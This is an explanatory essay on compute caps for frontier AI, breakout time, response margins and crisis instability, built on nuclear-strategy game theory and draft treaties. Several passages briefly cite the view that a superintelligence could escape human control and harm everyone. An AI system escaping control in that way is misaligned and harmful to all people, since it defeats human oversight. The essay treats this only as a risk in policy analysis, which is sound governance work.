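# Crisis instability and preemption incentives when AI breakout times are short

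## What AI breakout, compute caps and crisis instability mean

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that states and companies may use to train AI systems, or on the chips they may run without supervision. Researchers have proposed several, usually with the United States and China as the main parties. Any such cap would share a problem with nuclear arms control. A state that agrees not to build something often keeps most of what it would need to build it, and its rivals take this into account in a crisis.

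Suppose two rival states, A and B, have kept to a compute cap for three years. Their large data centers still serve older AI models to customers, while foreign inspectors and cameras watch. Then two warships collide, sailors die, and both militaries go on alert. In the same week, power use at one of A's data centers jumps overnight and a camera feed drops out for six hours. A blames a cooling fault. B's intelligence service sees several possible explanations, including that A has begun training a prohibited system. If it has, and the training takes only a few weeks, B has no time for a long inquiry. B could restart its own training, try to disable the data center, or declare A in breach. A knows that B is weighing these options, so even if the cooling fault is real, A now has a reason to act first.

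The case is invented because no compute cap is in force as of December 2026. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed to much less. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported plans for a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Two months later, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither understanding limits training. Claims about how states would behave under a cap therefore rest on theory, analogy with nuclear and other weapons, and simulated crises.

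### Why a limit on frontier AI is a limit on chips

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day. Developers train such a system on computers, which carry out an enormous number of calculations to adjust billions of numerical settings until the model does well on its training material. The usual unit for counting these calculations is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The total for a training run gives a rough idea of how capable the system will be.

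No single chip can train a frontier AI model in a useful time. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so frontier developers use thousands of chips. With 100,000 H100s, the two-year job would take roughly three hours if the work could be divided among the chips without loss, though in practice a little efficiency is lost.

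In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue for limiting computing power rather than dangerous abilities themselves because computing power is measurable and frontier training requires it. They cite a 1.5-billion-fold increase over fourteen years in the computing power used to train top models. Tests of a finished model can miss dangers that the testers never thought of, while a limit on computing operations applies before the model exists.

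A fixed compute cap becomes outdated, though. Scher and colleagues point to a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to about a third each year. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. As dangerous AI requires less computing power, more actors have that capacity, and enforcement gets harder.

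### A draft agreement as a worked example

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers regard superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. In November 2025 they published a full draft treaty to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. They think that could take decades. Other proposals are less demanding. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. The MIRI draft is more useful to analyze because it has articles, numbers and deadlines.

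The draft treaty sorts training runs by size. Below 10²² operations, anyone may train without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the state must report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must approve it in writing. The draft forbids runs above 10²⁴, a limit that between 50 and 100 models had passed by mid-2025. Further training of models that predate the agreement has a lower ceiling, 10²³, because copies of many such models are already public and no treaty can recall them. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, since progress there would weaken the numerical limits.

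To enforce the thresholds, each state would have 120 days from the agreement's start to register every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a declared facility that foreign inspectors can reach. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic would show whether a cluster was doing permitted work or prohibited training. If no method could show that, the chips would have to stay off.

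The provisions for handling suspected violations set short deadlines. A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues concede that even five may be too long. Suspected secret sites are subject to challenge inspections, with access due within 24 hours of the call. Calling one requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own soil, which is the inspection that would matter most in a crisis between them.

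Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if credible evidence shows that it is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the limits or "imminently intends" to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft calls them a last resort, to be used after sanctions and diplomacy except in emergencies, and the Council reviews each one for necessity and proportionality. Members promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation. A nuclear power whose data center has just been bombed might find that promise hard to keep. The drafters argue that states would take such steps with or without a treaty, and that written rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse easier to limit.

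### Breakout and breakout time

Breakout occurs when a party abandons the cap to build the prohibited AI system as fast as it can. The word comes from nuclear policy, where it describes a state's dash to produce enough weapon-grade material for a first bomb. A breakout may be secret or open, but inspections mostly address the secret kind. Scher and colleagues say that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. Breakout also differs from lawful withdrawal, for which their draft requires twelve months' notice. During that time, the departing state must give up or destroy its chip clusters.

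Breakout time runs from the decision to break out until the prohibited capability exists. It differs from the time needed to cross a legal threshold. A state with 100,000 H100s could pass a threshold of 10²⁴ operations in an afternoon and still be far from superintelligence, and nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would take. The chips, engineers, stored models and knowledge of training methods that a state keeps under the cap all shorten breakout time, chips most of all.

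MIRI's draft leaves AI chips in place because running existing models is valuable. If states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others ample time to step in. Scher and colleagues say they are optimistic that strong verification, with the political will to enforce it, would be enough. Whether it is enough depends on how breakout time compares with response time, which is the time other states need to detect a breakout, confirm it, decide what to do and make their response take effect. Gan argues that the time available to respond shrinks during a pause if computing power keeps growing.

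### Crisis instability, preemption and prevention

Crisis instability is a condition in which each side in a crisis gains by acting first, so fear of the other's action can itself cause conflict. In the textbook example, two air forces have their bombers parked in the open, and both commanders know that whoever attacks first destroys the other's planes on the ground. Even if neither commander wants a war, one can start because each thinks the other might be about to attack.

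Arms-race instability develops more slowly than crisis instability and can occur without a crisis. Each side builds more or better weapons in peacetime because it fears falling behind, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. A compute cap addresses this problem by removing the pressure to train a bigger model than the rival's. Even if it succeeds, both states could still have a strong reason to move first when the cap seems about to fail.

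Strategists also distinguish preemptive from preventive attacks by their timing. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack. Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967 is the usual example, though historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before Iraq had a nuclear weapon.

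An attack on a data center can be both preemptive and preventive. If B bombs A's chips because it thinks A will start a prohibited training run tomorrow, the attack is preemptive with respect to the breakout. With respect to war it looks preventive, because A was not about to attack anyone; B feared what A could do months later with the finished system. The MIRI draft shows how easily the two categories blur. It says that self-defense may require "pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence projects, and it lists as one precedent the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, which hit a program that had not produced a weapon. The label matters politically because governments find it far easier to justify attacking an imminent threat than a distant one.

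### What a state might gain by being first

The danger rests on the premise that the first state to build much stronger AI might gain a lasting advantage over the others. One way this could happen is through AI systems that can do AI research. Each generation would improve the next, until a lead of a few months became too large for any rival to close. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce superintelligence within months or a couple of years.

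The premise is disputed. The same MIRI researchers call the incentive to cheat illusory, because they expect a superintelligence built with present methods to escape control and kill winners and losers alike. Others doubt that a lead would last. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets about four-fifths of its early progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, though this figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement.

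In a crisis, governments' beliefs about the value of superintelligence matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. A government that thinks superintelligence would be worthless, or suicidal to build, still has to worry about a rival that disagrees.

### The three pressures

When breakout time is short, a crisis would push each side in a compute cap agreement toward breaking out first, attacking its rival's data centers, and accusing its rival on weak evidence.

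A state can have a reason to break out first even without aggressive plans. If it expects the cap to collapse anyway, it loses time each week it complies. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in a post about states outside the agreement, describes a government that decides to "dash for the finish line" because it thinks it can reach superintelligence before others can stop it. Other states would probably try to sabotage the project. If they had their own chips and doubted that sabotage would work, they might drop the agreement and race too. This reasoning applies even more strongly to members, because they would hold most of the world's AI hardware under the team's plan.

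The cap's design itself creates an incentive to attack. The MIRI draft gathers chips into declared sites partly because this leaves them "easier to surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence". The draft counts this as a strength because a state that knows its data centers are exposed has less reason to cheat. But the exposure also gives that state a reason to hurry, and gives a frightened rival a target at a known location.

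When a state has too little time to check its suspicions, it will find it hard to avoid treating evidence that has innocent explanations as proof of the most dangerous one. The draft goes some way toward making that worst-case reading the legal default. Under Article II, any unauthorized AI development that violates the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". There is good reason for this rule, because inspectors can measure a training run but not an intention. However, it gives a company's unauthorized run just over the limit the same initial legal meaning as a government's bid for superintelligence.

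## Breakout time against response time

In the invented crisis, B can safely investigate A's data center only if it will finish both the investigation and any response before A's prohibited system exists. Whether A's breakout time is short therefore depends on how long other states need to react. A year is short if they need fourteen months, but long if they need only two months.

The comparison between breakout time and response time comes from nuclear policy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defined an Iranian "breakout capability" as the point at which Iran could make the material for a bomb so quickly or so secretly that other states could not detect it and respond in time. By that definition, Iran could gain a breakout capability without adding any centrifuges if the inspectors monitoring it became slower.

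### The parts of response time

The response margin is what remains of breakout time after subtracting response time:

Response time = detection + confirmation + decision + time to take effect

Response margin = breakout time − response time

Detection lasts from the decision to break out until the other side notices a sign of it. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, uses "detection time" for the longest time that may pass between a state diverting nuclear material and inspectors discovering it. Under a compute cap, detection could take longer as the years pass. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the permitted amount of computing falls. Existing methods work poorly for small facilities, and better hardware fits the same computing power into a smaller building.

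Confirming a suspected violation well enough for a government to act on it can be slow. *The Iran Time Bomb*, a Washington Post article republished by the Bahraini research center Derasat, describes what would follow a suspected violation of the nuclear deal that Iran was then negotiating. American intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the national laboratories would first examine the data, perhaps for months. Washington would then give the IAEA the evidence, except for anything that might expose a source, and the IAEA would negotiate with Iran over access to the site, which could also take months. The decision would then go to the UN Security Council, which the article expects to take at least a few more months because Russia and China have vetoes. New sanctions could begin only after that, and they would need time to have an effect. The article concludes that a one-year breakout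 time might not be enough.

Some of that delay is procedural, and the short deadlines in MIRI's draft treaty could cut confirmation to a week or two if the accused state cooperated. The decision to respond is harder to schedule. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should trigger a response to a detected violation, and governments that have not settled this beforehand will have to argue about it while the training run continues.

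Nobody has measured these periods for AI, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose other states need 2 months to detect a breakout, 1.5 months to confirm it, 1 month to decide what to do and 1.5 months for the response to take effect. Their response time is 6 months. If the breakout takes 12 months, the margin is 6 months, and they can send inspectors back for a second look. If it takes 3 months, the margin is minus 3 months, and the prohibited system would exist two weeks before investigators confirmed that anyone was building it.

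The example assumes a secret breakout. If A announced that it was leaving the cap and restarting training, detection and confirmation would take almost no time. The response would then need 2.5 months, and even the three-month breakout would leave a margin of two weeks. Secrecy therefore helps a state with a short breakout time a great deal, and ambiguity helps somewhat. The Washington Post article predicted that Iran would advance through small infractions, each too minor to provoke a crisis. Such cheating lengthens both confirmation and decision.

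How long a response takes to work depends on which one states choose. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, quotes Gary Samore, a former Obama administration official, as saying that a year's notice would be "more than enough time to destroy the facility". The Washington Post article described a year as too short, but it was referring mostly to sanctions. Both could be right, since bombs work within hours and sanctions may take many months. As breakout time falls, the milder responses become useless first.

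A compute cap that copied the nuclear rule for detection time would have a negative margin by design. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group, quotes IAEA guidance that detection time should roughly match the time a state needs to turn diverted material into bomb components. The guidance cautiously assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else. Even so, inspectors who used all of that time would raise the alarm at about the moment the components were ready, leaving no time to confirm, decide or respond.

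### When the margin is negative

If B cannot finish a normal response in time, it can act on suspicion, authorize a response in advance, break out too, or accept the result. The first two options save time, and the table applies them to the three-month breakout. It uses the same illustrative numbers and rounds anything that takes only days down to zero.

| B's response | Detect | Confirm | Decide | Take effect | Total (months) | Margin (months) |
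|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four steps | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | −3 |
| Skip confirmation | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Skip confirmation and strike within days | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Confirm, then use a response authorized and prepared in advance | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Skip confirmation and use the prepared response | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

If B acts on suspicion, treating the first sign as sufficient, it saves six weeks in the example but is still late. To catch up, it must also choose a measure that works faster than sanctions, such as sabotage or an air strike. A negative margin therefore pushes B to act on weaker evidence and use more violent measures, which makes mistakes both more likely and more harmful.

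Advance authorization would let governments agree in peacetime on what evidence triggers which response, and build the means beforehand. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) describes the most ambitious version, proposals for states to hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any of them could then halt a rival's work by withholding its key. Finke hopes for such a system but does not assume that states will have one. It would almost eliminate the time a response needs to take effect, and a state could hand the key back after a false alarm, whereas an air strike cannot be undone. In the example, though, B would still be two weeks late if it waited for confirmation. Only faster detection or faster confirmation could close that gap.

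B can limit A's lead by breaking out too, but this won't stop A. In Gan's model, the compliant state responds this way to a timely discovery if recovering its strategic position is worth the extra cost and risk. Doing so lawfully may take too long, even with a shorter notice period than the twelve months in MIRI's draft. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, so that members can stay ahead of an outsider that has acquired the chips and started building. If A's breakout takes three months and B gives four months' notice on the day A begins, the notice expires a month after A finishes.

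B might also accept the result. It may doubt that A's system will work, expect to catch up, or judge that a war between nuclear powers would be worse than falling behind. Accepting adds the least to the crisis, but B has reason to hide this choice, because A would have less reason to comply if it knew that B would accept a successful breakout.

### Errors in the estimate

So far, B has known A's breakout time. In practice B would have only an estimate, and estimates can differ widely, as they did over Iran. In June 2015 Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas wrote that the proposed deal would give Iran a breakout time of about three months, while President Obama had announced twelve. Harvard's Belfer Center gave Kuperman's article a mock prize for confusing the public debate, and an analyst at the Brookings Institution also rejected his argument. Whoever was right, informed people assessing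 the same deal differed by a factor of four. With a six-month response time, Obama's figure gives a margin of six months and Kuperman's gives minus three.

Counting equipment does not settle such disputes. The Belfer Center's *How to Make Sure Iran's One Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does not Shrink* summarizes a warning by Olli Heinonen and Simon Henderson that nobody outside Iran knew exactly how efficient its centrifuges were, so American estimates of its capacity could be dangerously low. A compute cap would have the same weakness. Inspectors might count every chip in a data center and still not know how good A's unpublished training methods are. A could correct B's estimate by opening its laboratories, but doing so would show B the methods that make A's breakout time short.

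This uncertainty can matter as much as the length of the breakout. Two hypothetical caps, both with a response time of six months, illustrate this. Under the first, everybody knows that a breakout takes exactly eight months, so B can always wait for confirmation and have two months to spare. Under the second, B's experts give equal odds to four, twelve and twenty months. The average is twelve months, but there is a one-in-three chance that B's response will come two months too late. The chance of a twenty-month breakout does not make up for this, because a response that arrives fourteen months early is hardly more useful than one that arrives six months early. B therefore has more reason to act on suspicion under the second cap, even though its average breakout is longer.

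An estimate that is right when the states sign can also become wrong without either side cheating. Gan models a leader and a follower that have both paused, and asks how long the follower would need to catch the paused leader if it secretly resumed. The follower is racing to match the leader rather than to reach superintelligence, but the test has the same form, because the leader must detect the violation and restart before the follower catches up. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. If detecting and restarting took six months, the margin would shrink from 6 months to about 2.6 after a year, and after two years the response would come about a week late. Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the decline depends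 on the growth in computing power, so a cap that also froze the stock of chips would avoid it. Otherwise, Gan argues, a long agreement needs a response standard that tightens over time, an earlier scheduled restart or other safeguards.

### A planned breakout time of two to three years

A treaty could set a minimum breakout time instead of a fixed limit on chips, training runs or capabilities. A September 2026 proposal, written quickly to appear before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, recommends this approach. States would first define the dangerous level, such as AI that can improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. They would then keep permitted AI far enough below that level that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach it.

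The template is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year from a bomb. The author blames the deal's collapse on politics largely unrelated to that one-year margin, and admits that the analogy is imperfect. Enriching one pound of uranium does not make the next pound easier to enrich, whereas each new AI model helps researchers build its successor. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability should therefore take less time than the fifth before it. A model 80 percent of the way there might be harmless but still leave too little time to catch a state that kept going.

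The same acceleration makes breakout time hard to predict, so the author asks for more than one year. The author wants confidence that the true figure is at least a year, so that slow institutions can react, but concedes that this minimum is somewhat arbitrary. A plan for three years that yields only one is tolerable, but a plan for one year might yield only four months. Both are off by a factor of three, and with a six-month response time they leave margins of 6 months and minus 2 months. If the error were a factor of four, as in the dispute over Iran, a three-year plan would leave a margin of 3 months, and a two-year plan, the lower end of the proposed range, would leave none.

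Freezing AI at its existing level would not meet the target, because the author believed in September 2026 that AI was only one to two years from fully autonomous self-improvement. The proposal would therefore destroy the stored weights (the numerical settings that make up a trained model) of at least the strongest systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6. States could make up part of the difference by allowing fewer chips, because a stronger model with few chips may give the same breakout time as a weaker one with many. They would also keep adjusting these limits. For example, if someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority in charge might order the deletion of the best permitted model. But deletion cannot push the starting point back beyond the models that anyone can already download, which the author estimated were six to eight months behind the leaders.

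Barnett and Scher (2025) had earlier warned, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, that limits on chips might not prevent a short breakout time. If a state has AI that can automate AI research, its breakout time may be very short even with little computing power. Such a system could do the work of a large research staff, including the search for training methods that need fewer chips. Barnett and Scher give no figure, and they list how long breakout time needs to be as an open question. Both also worked on MIRI's draft treaty. In its 2026 version, Scher and colleagues judge the plan technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but say that advances in AI could weaken it. On that view, a treaty that would leave a comfortable margin if states signed it this year might not if they signed it several years from now.

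Barnett and Scher also suggest deleting the most capable systems and going back to weaker ones, but they think it would be difficult to verify that a state had done so. Chips fill buildings and draw power that inspectors can measure, while a copy of a model's weights fits on a few storage drives. A state that secretly kept a copy would have a much shorter breakout time than its rivals had planned for.

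## Fear of surprise attack in nuclear strategy

A government that suspects its rival of keeping a secret copy of a deleted model may feel it has to act before it can be sure. Nuclear strategists faced a more severe version of this problem in the 1950s, when a surprise attack might have destroyed most of a superpower's bombers on the ground. They worked out how strongly a state that prefers peace must fear attack before it strikes first. Writers on AI now often borrow their answers, although data centers differ from missiles in ways that change some of the conclusions.

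### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling named the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a man hears a noise at night, takes his gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may expect the man to shoot, or think the man expects him to shoot, and each further guess of this kind adds a reason to fire.

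A simple game captures the problem. Two states each choose to wait or to strike, without knowing what the other will choose. Each state faces four possible outcomes, and a letter stands for how good or bad each one is:

- P: both states wait, and peace continues.
- F: this state strikes first while the other waits.
- S: this state waits while the other strikes first.
- M: both states strike.

Peace is the best outcome for both, and suffering a first strike is the worst. Let q be one state's estimate of the probability that the other will strike. On average, its two choices are then worth:

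Waiting = (1 − q)P + qS

Striking = (1 − q)F + qM

Striking is better when the second value exceeds the first. Rearranging gives q(M − S) > (1 − q)(P − F), and solving for q gives the threshold:

q > (P − F) / ((P − F) + (M − S))

A side loses P − F by attacking a rival that would have kept the peace, and M − S by waiting when the rival was going to attack. Schelling gives an equivalent condition in a footnote.

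Suppose a state's payoff is 0 for peace, −20 for striking first, −60 for a mutual strike and −100 for suffering a first strike. A needless attack then lowers its payoff by 20 and a mistaken wait lowers it by 40, so striking is the better choice when the chance of being attacked is above 20/60, or one third. If the state puts that chance at 25 percent, the expected payoff is −25 for waiting and −30 for striking, so it waits. At 40 percent, the expected payoffs are −40 and −36, so it strikes, even though a successful first strike would leave it worse off than peace.

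More accurate missiles would let the attacker destroy more of the other side's weapons. If that reduced the loss from striking first to 5, the threshold would drop to 5/45, or about 0.11. A government that saw a one-in-nine chance of being attacked would then have enough reason to start a war, although neither government had become more aggressive.

Schelling found that the intuitive spiral of fear, in which each side grows more likely to attack because the other has, often does not occur. He gave each player a known probability of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and chose payoffs that made it rational to attack when the other player's probability of attacking exceeded one half. When both probabilities were 0.2, rational players waited, and knowing about each other's worries made no difference. When one player's probability was 0.8, the other had to attack in self-defense, and the first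 player, foreseeing this, attacked too. The players' fear of each other's fear did not gradually raise the risk of war. Rational players attacked only when a known probability was already high enough to make one of them strike, and otherwise both waited.

Fear can build up gradually when both sides depend on imperfect warning. Radar operators may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or an attacking plane for a seagull, and for a given radar, a rule that makes one mistake rarer makes the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will demand less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to start a war in response to a false alarm. This puts its rival in more danger, so the rival has reason to demand less evidence too. Depending on the payoffs and the quality of the warning systems, the risk can settle at a higher level or keep rising. Both sides would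 gain from an agreement to demand more evidence, but neither could easily check that the other was keeping it, because the standard of evidence is a rule for future decisions and inspectors cannot see it.

### Why vulnerable forces invite attack

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack and still reach their targets. Many people at the time believed that nuclear weapons on both sides would keep the peace automatically. One journalist had claimed that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union that had ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate bases in strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.

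Costs also favored the attacker. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile that could destroy it cost about sixteen million. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the attacker's advantage at about ten to one. Spreading the bombers over more bases helped only up to a point, because a new base cost far more than another missile. If both superpowers had forces like this, he wrote, they would be like two gunmen in a Western, where shooting first offers the only reasonable hope of surviving.

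The remedy was second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as submarines at sea and missiles in hardened underground silos. Such forces raise the threshold in two ways. If B's missiles can survive, A's first strike brings heavy retaliation, so F gets worse. If A's missiles can survive, A has less to lose by waiting, so S improves. When S is no worse than M, the threshold reaches 1, and a state gains nothing by striking even if it is certain that an attack is coming.

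Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND analyst, named this threshold the "critical risk". *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) uses a slightly simpler version of the game to criticize plans for unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily have destroyed the missiles in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to American retaliation, but they would have made an American first strike much more damaging. Soviet leaders would then have had more to fear from waiting, and American leaders would have had more to gain from striking first, which would have lowered the critical risk on both sides.

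The table puts illustrative numbers on these cases from one state's point of view.

| Situation | P | F | M | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have vulnerable forces | 0 | −20 | −60 | −100 | 0.33 |
| A first strike becomes more effective | 0 | −5 | −60 | −100 | 0.11 |
| The rival adds powerful but exposed missiles | 0 | −22 | −60 | −160 | 0.18 |
| Both sides have survivable forces | 0 | −50 | −60 | −65 | 0.91 |

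This reasoning overturned some common ideas about disarmament. Schelling argued that weapons that can kill only civilians are in one sense defensive, because they cannot destroy the other side's missiles and so give their owner no reason to shoot first. He also showed that a low limit on missiles can be more dangerous than a high one. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter attack, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state owns 200 missiles, an attacker needs just over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If it owns 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. With small arsenals, a fairly small number of hidden missiles could therefore decide a war.

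Governments eventually adopted much of this reasoning. In a joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union set out to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike by giving priority to "highly survivable systems". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that argues against a race to superintelligence, cites this statement.

### Offense, defense and the problem of telling them apart

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis extended the argument beyond nuclear weapons. He started from the fact that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make its neighbors less safe. How bad this problem gets depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A state can protect itself without frightening others if defending is easier and the preparations look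 different. But when attacking is easier and the preparations look alike, even a peaceful state has to arm like an aggressor and may have to strike first in a crisis.

Jervis's closest historical match for the dangerous combination is Europe before 1914. Its leaders acted on the belief that whoever attacked first would win quickly, though trenches and machine guns actually gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. For the safe combination, he points to submarine missiles as they were in the 1970s. They were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were a poor weapon against other submarines, so one side could build more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Land-based missiles could be used either to attack the other side's forces or to retaliate, which made it hard to judge why a rival was building them.

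He also explains why some states can be patient. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had clearly shown its intentions. In the terms of a compute cap, it had a positive response margin. Austria's margin was negative because it had strong powers on its borders and would already have been in serious danger by the time it was sure of a threat. It therefore insisted on a right to interfere in its neighbors' affairs.

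### Silos and data centers

A large data center is more like one of Wohlstetter's bomber bases than a hardened silo. It stays in one place, and under a cap like MIRI's it would be a declared site. It also concentrates even more value in one location than a bomber base does. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100 chips cost around $3 billion. If destroying them took fifty cruise missiles at $2 million each, the attacker would spend $100 million, a thirtieth of the value of the chips alone.

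But an attacker that destroyed the bombers at Wohlstetter's bases protected its own cities and airfields, which is why M is so much better than S in the nuclear game. Destroying B's chips leaves B with all its missiles and bombers. If A expects B to bomb its data centers, bombing B's first will not save A's, and it gives B another reason to retaliate. If both states fear only attacks on their data centers, M may be no better than S, and the reciprocal fear largely disappears. If B fears a breakout by A, however, it still has a reason to strike early, because destroying A's chips could stop A's training run. That reason depends on what B thinks A is doing with its computers, and much less on whether B thinks A is about to attack.

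A nuclear state would keep its deterrent after losing its data centers, so an attacker would risk a very severe response. That makes F worse and raises the threshold. *The Manhattan Trap* points to an opposite effect. A cyberattack or conventional strike on data centers might look containable, so a government might be more willing to order one than a nuclear strike. Lower stakes alone do not make the game safer. If every loss in the first example were a tenth as large, the threshold would still be one third, because it depends only on the ratio between the loss from a needless attack and the loss from a mistaken wait.

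The two cases differ more clearly in timing. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, so a president who waits for certainty may lose the forces needed to respond. A rival that starts training a model poses a less immediate threat, because the run takes weeks or months and the rival must then turn the finished system into military or economic power. The pressure to "use it or lose it" is also weaker. A threatened missile crew can launch within minutes, but a state that fears an attack on its data center cannot finish a three-month training run before the attack. Restarting the run would leave the chips just as exposed and give the attacker a better reason to strike.

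That comfort depends on what the finished system could do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that advanced AI might locate all of a country's hardened mobile launchers, or make possible a missile defense that stops retaliation. (The paper also uses the nuclear analogy to propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.) *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI-based intelligence could reveal the positions of nuclear submarines, and that autonomous weapons could attack command centers very quickly. If AI could do these things, a state that lost the race might eventually lose its ability to retaliate, and a rival's breakout would look like the early stage of a disarming strike.

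Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They reply that unjustified worries about a first strike might still make states quick to strike in a crisis. Fearon's argument would reassure a government only if the government believed it, and governments can be confident and wrong about military matters, as the leaders of 1914 were about offense.

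An attack on a data center would also destroy less of what matters than an attack on a silo. A missile destroyed in its silo is out of the war, but engineers who lose a data center still know how to train the model, and copies of its weights may be stored elsewhere. The attacker gains the time its rival needs to find or make new chips. To have a lasting effect, it would have to keep attacking or strike the chip factories, which *The Manhattan Trap* also lists as possible targets. A first strike is therefore less useful than it looks, and suffering one is less disastrous. However, the surviving knowledge does not deter an attacker as a surviving submarine does, because engineers can use it to rebuild but not to retaliate.

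### What carries over to a compute cap

The threshold carries over to AI, since it needs only four payoffs and a probability. So does the idea that valuable, unprotected targets tempt an attacker. The main nuclear remedy, putting weapons on submarines, does not transfer well. Submarines stabilize deterrence because nobody can find them, and a treaty can limit their number without revealing where they are. Inspectors verifying a compute cap have to know where the chips are and what they are doing, so a state that hid computing power to protect it from attack would be breaking the agreement.

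Schelling's argument for larger arsenals applies only partly to AI. A state with many data centers would be harder to cripple with one attack, but it could not retaliate with its remaining chips, and they would shorten its breakout time. His warning about low limits on arsenals applies better. If two states keep very little computing power, a modest secret stock of chips can put one of them far ahead.

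Fear of a shared catastrophe also works differently with AI. Nuclear deterrence relies on the attacker's fear of a disaster that its own attack would cause. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), the disaster is an AI system that escapes control and harms everyone, whoever built it. Tan shows that in a race for such a system, the harm from a disaster appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out, so even an enormous danger does not slow them down. But Tan's players are already racing. The result changes under a working cap, because both players can then avoid the danger by waiting.

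Let F, M and S now be the values of building the system first, both states building it, and letting the rival build it alone. Suppose they are +10, −30 and −70, with mutual restraint at 0. Each state would then break out regardless of what it expected the other to do. Now add an expected loss of 30 from an accident, which both states suffer if either builds. The values become −20, −60 and −100, and the threshold is again one third. A shared loss of 90 raises the threshold to two thirds. A greater danger therefore makes the cap more stable as long as each state thinks the other is probably complying. A state that is sure its rival has left the cap still does better by building too, as in Tan's race.

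Data centers are easier to destroy than to protect, and from the outside, a cluster that serves customers looks much like one that is training a prohibited system. Without inspections, a compute cap would therefore come close to Jervis's most dangerous world. With good inspections, states could tell the two uses apart and would have some of the warning time he associates with safer worlds.

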